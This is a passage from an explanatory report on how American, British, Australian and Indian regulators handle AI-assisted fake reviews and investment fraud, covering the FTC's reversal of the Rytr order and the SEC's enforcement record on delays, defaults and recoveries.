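No court ruled on either argument. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* that in 25 years the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, almost always to change an order rather than cancel it. A future commission could revive the 2024 theory, and state authorities could bring similar cases under their own laws. The FTC sent its ten warning letters on the day it announced the reversal, and DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent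 order* (2025) treats the two actions as a guide to the agency's priorities. For now the FTC is pursuing businesses that use fake reviews and leaving toolmakers alone when it cannot show they knew of the deception.

#### Toolmakers the reversal would not protect

Some suppliers would still be liable under the narrower approach. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* describes the FTC's 2024 case against Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform that allegedly inflated its clients' ratings and review counts. The FTC accused both Rytr and Sitejabber of supplying clients with the means to deceive, but Sitejabber allegedly produced the misleading ratings itself, so the agency did not have to guess what clients did with them.

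A company that sold bank statements with editable balances would also be in legal trouble, because the product is designed to deceive. Fuller's alleged use of ChatGPT is very different, because a chatbot that can write a letter from an auditor has many honest uses, and OpenAI is not known to have had any warning about him. An AI company would be in a much weaker legal position if it kept serving an account after learning from WhatsApp or the police that the account belonged to a scam centre.

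Securities law leads to a similar result. The SEC can sue someone who knowingly or recklessly gives a fraudster substantial help, but merely selling software that the fraudster later misuses does not meet that standard. Any test based on knowledge can discourage companies from looking for fraud, because a provider that studies its users' conversations may find scams it then has to deal with, while one that keeps no records can more easily plead ignorance.

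### Britain, Australia and India

Britain has banned fake reviews since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The ban covers submitting a fake review, commissioning one, and hiding that a reviewer received an incentive. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, while the FTC must go to court to obtain civil penalties.

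The British ban also covers services that help traders obtain fake reviews. A British case against a tool like Rytr's would probably depend on whether a review generator with some honest uses counts as such a service. The regulator would not need to rely on a theory that courts developed for other products.

In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows only authorised firms to invite the public to invest or to approve somebody else's invitation, with some exemptions. Breaking this rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that an unauthorised seller's track record was forged. Authorised firms that present past performance generally have to show at least five years of results, or the whole record if it is shorter, and they must not make past performance the most prominent part of the message.

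Australia's consumer law and the equivalent law for financial services ban false testimonials, and courts treat a disputed testimonial as misleading unless the seller offers evidence to the contrary. A seller quoting a customer would have to produce something to suggest that the customer exists and made the statement. Once the seller does so, the regulator has to prove its case in the usual way. A similar rule applies to forecasts, which count as misleading if the seller had no reasonable grounds for them, so a promise to double investors' money in 45 days would be difficult to defend.

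India's market regulator, SEBI, lets registered advisers advertise past results only if they follow its verification rules, so it can act against an unverified figure without first showing that it is false.

Under all three systems the regulator can win without tracing how the seller made the proof. This becomes more useful as forgeries get harder to detect, but only against sellers the regulator can identify. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes black markets in Canada where businesses openly buy five-star reviews, often through Facebook, and specialised websites that coordinate individuals or bots. A ban on fake reviews does little about such sellers if they use false names or work abroad.

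### The enforcement record

American regulators have won most of the concluded investment cases described so far, many by default. Their record on speed and money is much weaker.

#### How often a filing names a tool

Of its cases on false track records, sham advisers and fake trading platforms, the SEC attributes a document to a named generative tool only in the one against Fuller. In the Morocoin complaint, the SEC alleges the advertisements contained deepfakes but does not identify the software. AI is far more often part of the sales pitch, as in the Rimar and Cryptoaiml cases. Those cases stood out partly because the sellers advertised AI, so the share of all investment fraud filings that name a tool is probably even smaller.

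These numbers are a poor guide to how often fraudsters use AI, partly because so many cases end by default. When a defendant does not appear, nobody questions witnesses or examines computers in court.

#### How long cases take

Regulators usually sue long after the money has moved:

| Case | Last fundraising, or date of the false filing | SEC complaint | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom Capital | December 2023 | August 2024 | 8 months |
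| Morocoin and its clubs | January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 months |
| AI Financial Education Foundation | July 2024 | November 2025 | 16 months |
| Cryptoaiml | March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 months |
| Fuller | April 2024 | May 2026 | 25 months |

The dates for Wisdom Capital, another supposed exempt reporting adviser, come from the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment against Investment Adviser That Made Misrepresentations* (2026), and those for the foundation come from the SEC (2026). The table understates the delay for victims, because most schemes had already been running for months. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) dates the start of Fuller's scheme to October 2022, 43 months before the complaint.

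Such delays matter because defendants can move crypto abroad in minutes. They rarely help defendants in court, since the SEC generally has five years to seek penalties and longer to recover the proceeds of deliberate fraud. About 19 months before the SEC sued Fuller, a lawsuit by his investors had put his assets under a receiver's control, and he had filed for bankruptcy.

Regulators have the best chance of acting earlier against false filings, because the violation is complete when someone submits the form. The SEC could in principle check each new adviser's address and auditor within days. Wisdom Capital is the most encouraging case, but even there the SEC took eight months to sue and another two years to obtain a judgment.

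#### Whether anyone answers

The SEC and FTC obtained judgments or settlements against Fuller, Rimar's owner and the founders of TruHeight, all of whom had real names and known addresses. Many of the others were shells. AI Financial Education Foundation never appeared in court, and the 38 entities did not produce the records that the SEC's lawyers requested. Knab (2026) reports in *Ten Shells, One Playbook* that Wisdom Capital also lost by default, with a penalty of $1,152,316, but argues that the penalty matters less than how cheap it has become to look like a legitimate adviser.

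A judgment against a shell company can still remove a false filing from public view, but its operators can set up another company. Criminal charges that stop one supplier of shells could do more than several default judgments. Simpson Thacher reports that prosecutors link Guanhua Su, the indicted Hong Kong businessman, to all six sham advisers the SEC sued in November 2025, and describe the advisers as part of a scheme that allegedly cost investors hundreds of millions of dollars. But the US ended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020, so a suspect who stays there may never face trial in the US.

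#### What money comes back

The amount a court orders is often a poor guide to what victims receive. The judgment against Fuller comes to about $13.9 million, more than the $12.3 million he allegedly raised. But he is bankrupt and allegedly spent about half of the investors' money on himself, and most of the rest had already gone to some investors at the expense of others.

The penalties against Wisdom Capital and AI Financial Education Foundation, each a little over $1.1 million, are for false filings and don't show how much anyone lost. Even defendants who cooperate may pay back only a fraction of what investors put in. The Rimar settlement came to roughly $524,000 in penalties, repayments and interest, about 14% of the $3.725 million its backers had invested.

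Madoff's victims did far better. The trustee in that case has recovered more than $14 billion, largely from people and funds that had withdrawn more than they put in. Those investors were identifiable, and many were rich. A scam centre's proceeds usually go to launderers, who are hard to find and unlikely to settle.

Seizing the crypto itself can avoid that problem. In October 2025 US prosecutors filed a forfeiture case over roughly 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. They linked the coins to Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, whom they accused of running investment scams from forced-labour compounds. Prince Group denied the allegations. Victims who want a share have to show that their payments went to his alleged network.
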